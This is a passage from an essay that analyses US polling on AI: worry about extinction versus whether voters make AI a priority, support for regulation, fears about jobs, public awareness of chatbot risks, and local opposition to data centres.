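Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because the people who join may be unusual or careless. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly selected panel. YouGov uses an opt-in panel and pays its members, so its polls, including those for CBS News, need more caution when they show a small minority holding an extreme view. They are less likely to mislead about what most people think.

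### Concern that does not become a priority

People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't seem to treat it as an urgent political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of other voters. Because the published shares are rounded, the 7% could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even so, voters who expected extinction were only slightly more likely, if at all, to make AI a priority.

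The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", overstates the result. A voter who could pick only two issues might choose the cost of living and health care because they affect her this month, or because she thinks politicians could do something about them. Still, very few of these voters were pressing for a response in June.

Open questions, which people answer in their own words, are another check on prompted ones. Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In its poll of 2 to 16 February 2026, 29% named government and political leadership and 20% named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation, according to Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*. AI was not among the top four answers, although a month later 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities. Open questions can understate worry, though,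 because someone who says "the economy" may be thinking of what AI will do to it.

People do support action on AI when pollsters propose it. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

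But agreeing with a proposal is easy, and voters who want action have no obvious way to vote for it. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. If neither party is better placed to act, politicians have little to gain by appealing to the 64%, and voters have little reason to put AI ahead of issues on which the parties clearly differ.

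The timing of these polls may also make concern look steadier than it is. Politico, CBS News, Reuters, YouGov, Quinnipiac and the Associated Press all polled within about two weeks after the September warnings, when 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Pollsters ask more questions about a subject when it is in the news, so they are more likely to measure concern at its peak than afterward.

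### Fear of a forecast

Most of the poll questions are about the future. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026) that he feared for his job. "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7", he said. His fear is real, but he was picturing something that had not yet happened to him, which is different from noticing that fewer firms are hiring drivers.

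The theory would be tested if people noticed a harm under way, but the polls contain little evidence that they have. In the Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the country, but 30% thought it hurt their own lives, 26% thought it helped, and 43% saw no difference. In the October poll by Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. Most people's worry seems to be about what AI is doing, or will do, to other people.

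The clearest candidate for a diffuse AI harm already under way is the gap in young workers' employment. Economists found it in payroll records and still disagree about whether AI is to blame. Young people may have felt it, but a survey that asks whether AI will reduce jobs over the next 20 years can't distinguish graduates who have struggled to find work from those who have only read about AI's effect on jobs.

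Voters do appear to respond differently where AI has already arrived. When The Argument asked about banning automation in various industries, voters opposed a ban in most of them. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain says are the two industries most exposed to AI already. This supports his view that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects, but the evidence is only suggestive. Voters may also have long-standing sympathy for factory workers, whose jobs machines were replacing well before ChatGPT.

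People also notice some of AI's faults much more readily than others. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans recruited online descriptions of problems with an imaginary chatbot, such as inventing a fact or giving a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with an allergy. Participants widely recognised faults in the chatbot's answers, but were often unaware of faults that come from the developer's earlier decisions, such as how to collect data.

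The Carnegie Mellon University researchers based their 24 scenarios on publicly reported incidents. They left out the resources that AI consumes because that harm does not usually show up in any one conversation. This made sense for a survey built on scenarios, but it meant the survey could not have measured awareness of a harm like the AI adviser's, which has no incident to describe.

A forecast can still lead to action before anyone notices the harm, as the warning about CFCs did in the 1970s. But consumers could respond to that warning by choosing a different spray can, while a truck driver has no such choice about AI. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

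### Data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, have come closest to causing public alarm in the strict sense. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly citing electricity costs, water use and noise. In Ipsos's October poll, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own community. Birnbaum reports that after protests in many places, data centres had become one of the most potent AI issues in the midterm campaign.

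Data centres meet nearly all the conditions that mattered for earlier diffuse harms. Residents can hear a data centre, they know which company owns it, and they have neighbours to organise with and a local authority that has to approve the building. Higher electricity prices are a diffuse harm, adding a few dollars to each of millions of bills, but people see them directly, as they do other prices. Economists may disagree about how much of the rise in a household's bill comes from data centres, but, as with inflation, people have become alarmed without waiting for economists to agree.

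This alarm has little to do with misaligned AI. A data centre would use as much electricity and make as much noise whether or not its AI did what the developers wanted. Limits on building data centres could still slow AI down, much as a story about a blackmailer helped Australia's campaign against ordinary social media. But a company could answer most of the objections people gave to Quinnipiac by building its data centres far from towns, cooling them with little water and paying for its own power stations, and none of that would restrict which AI systems it ran.
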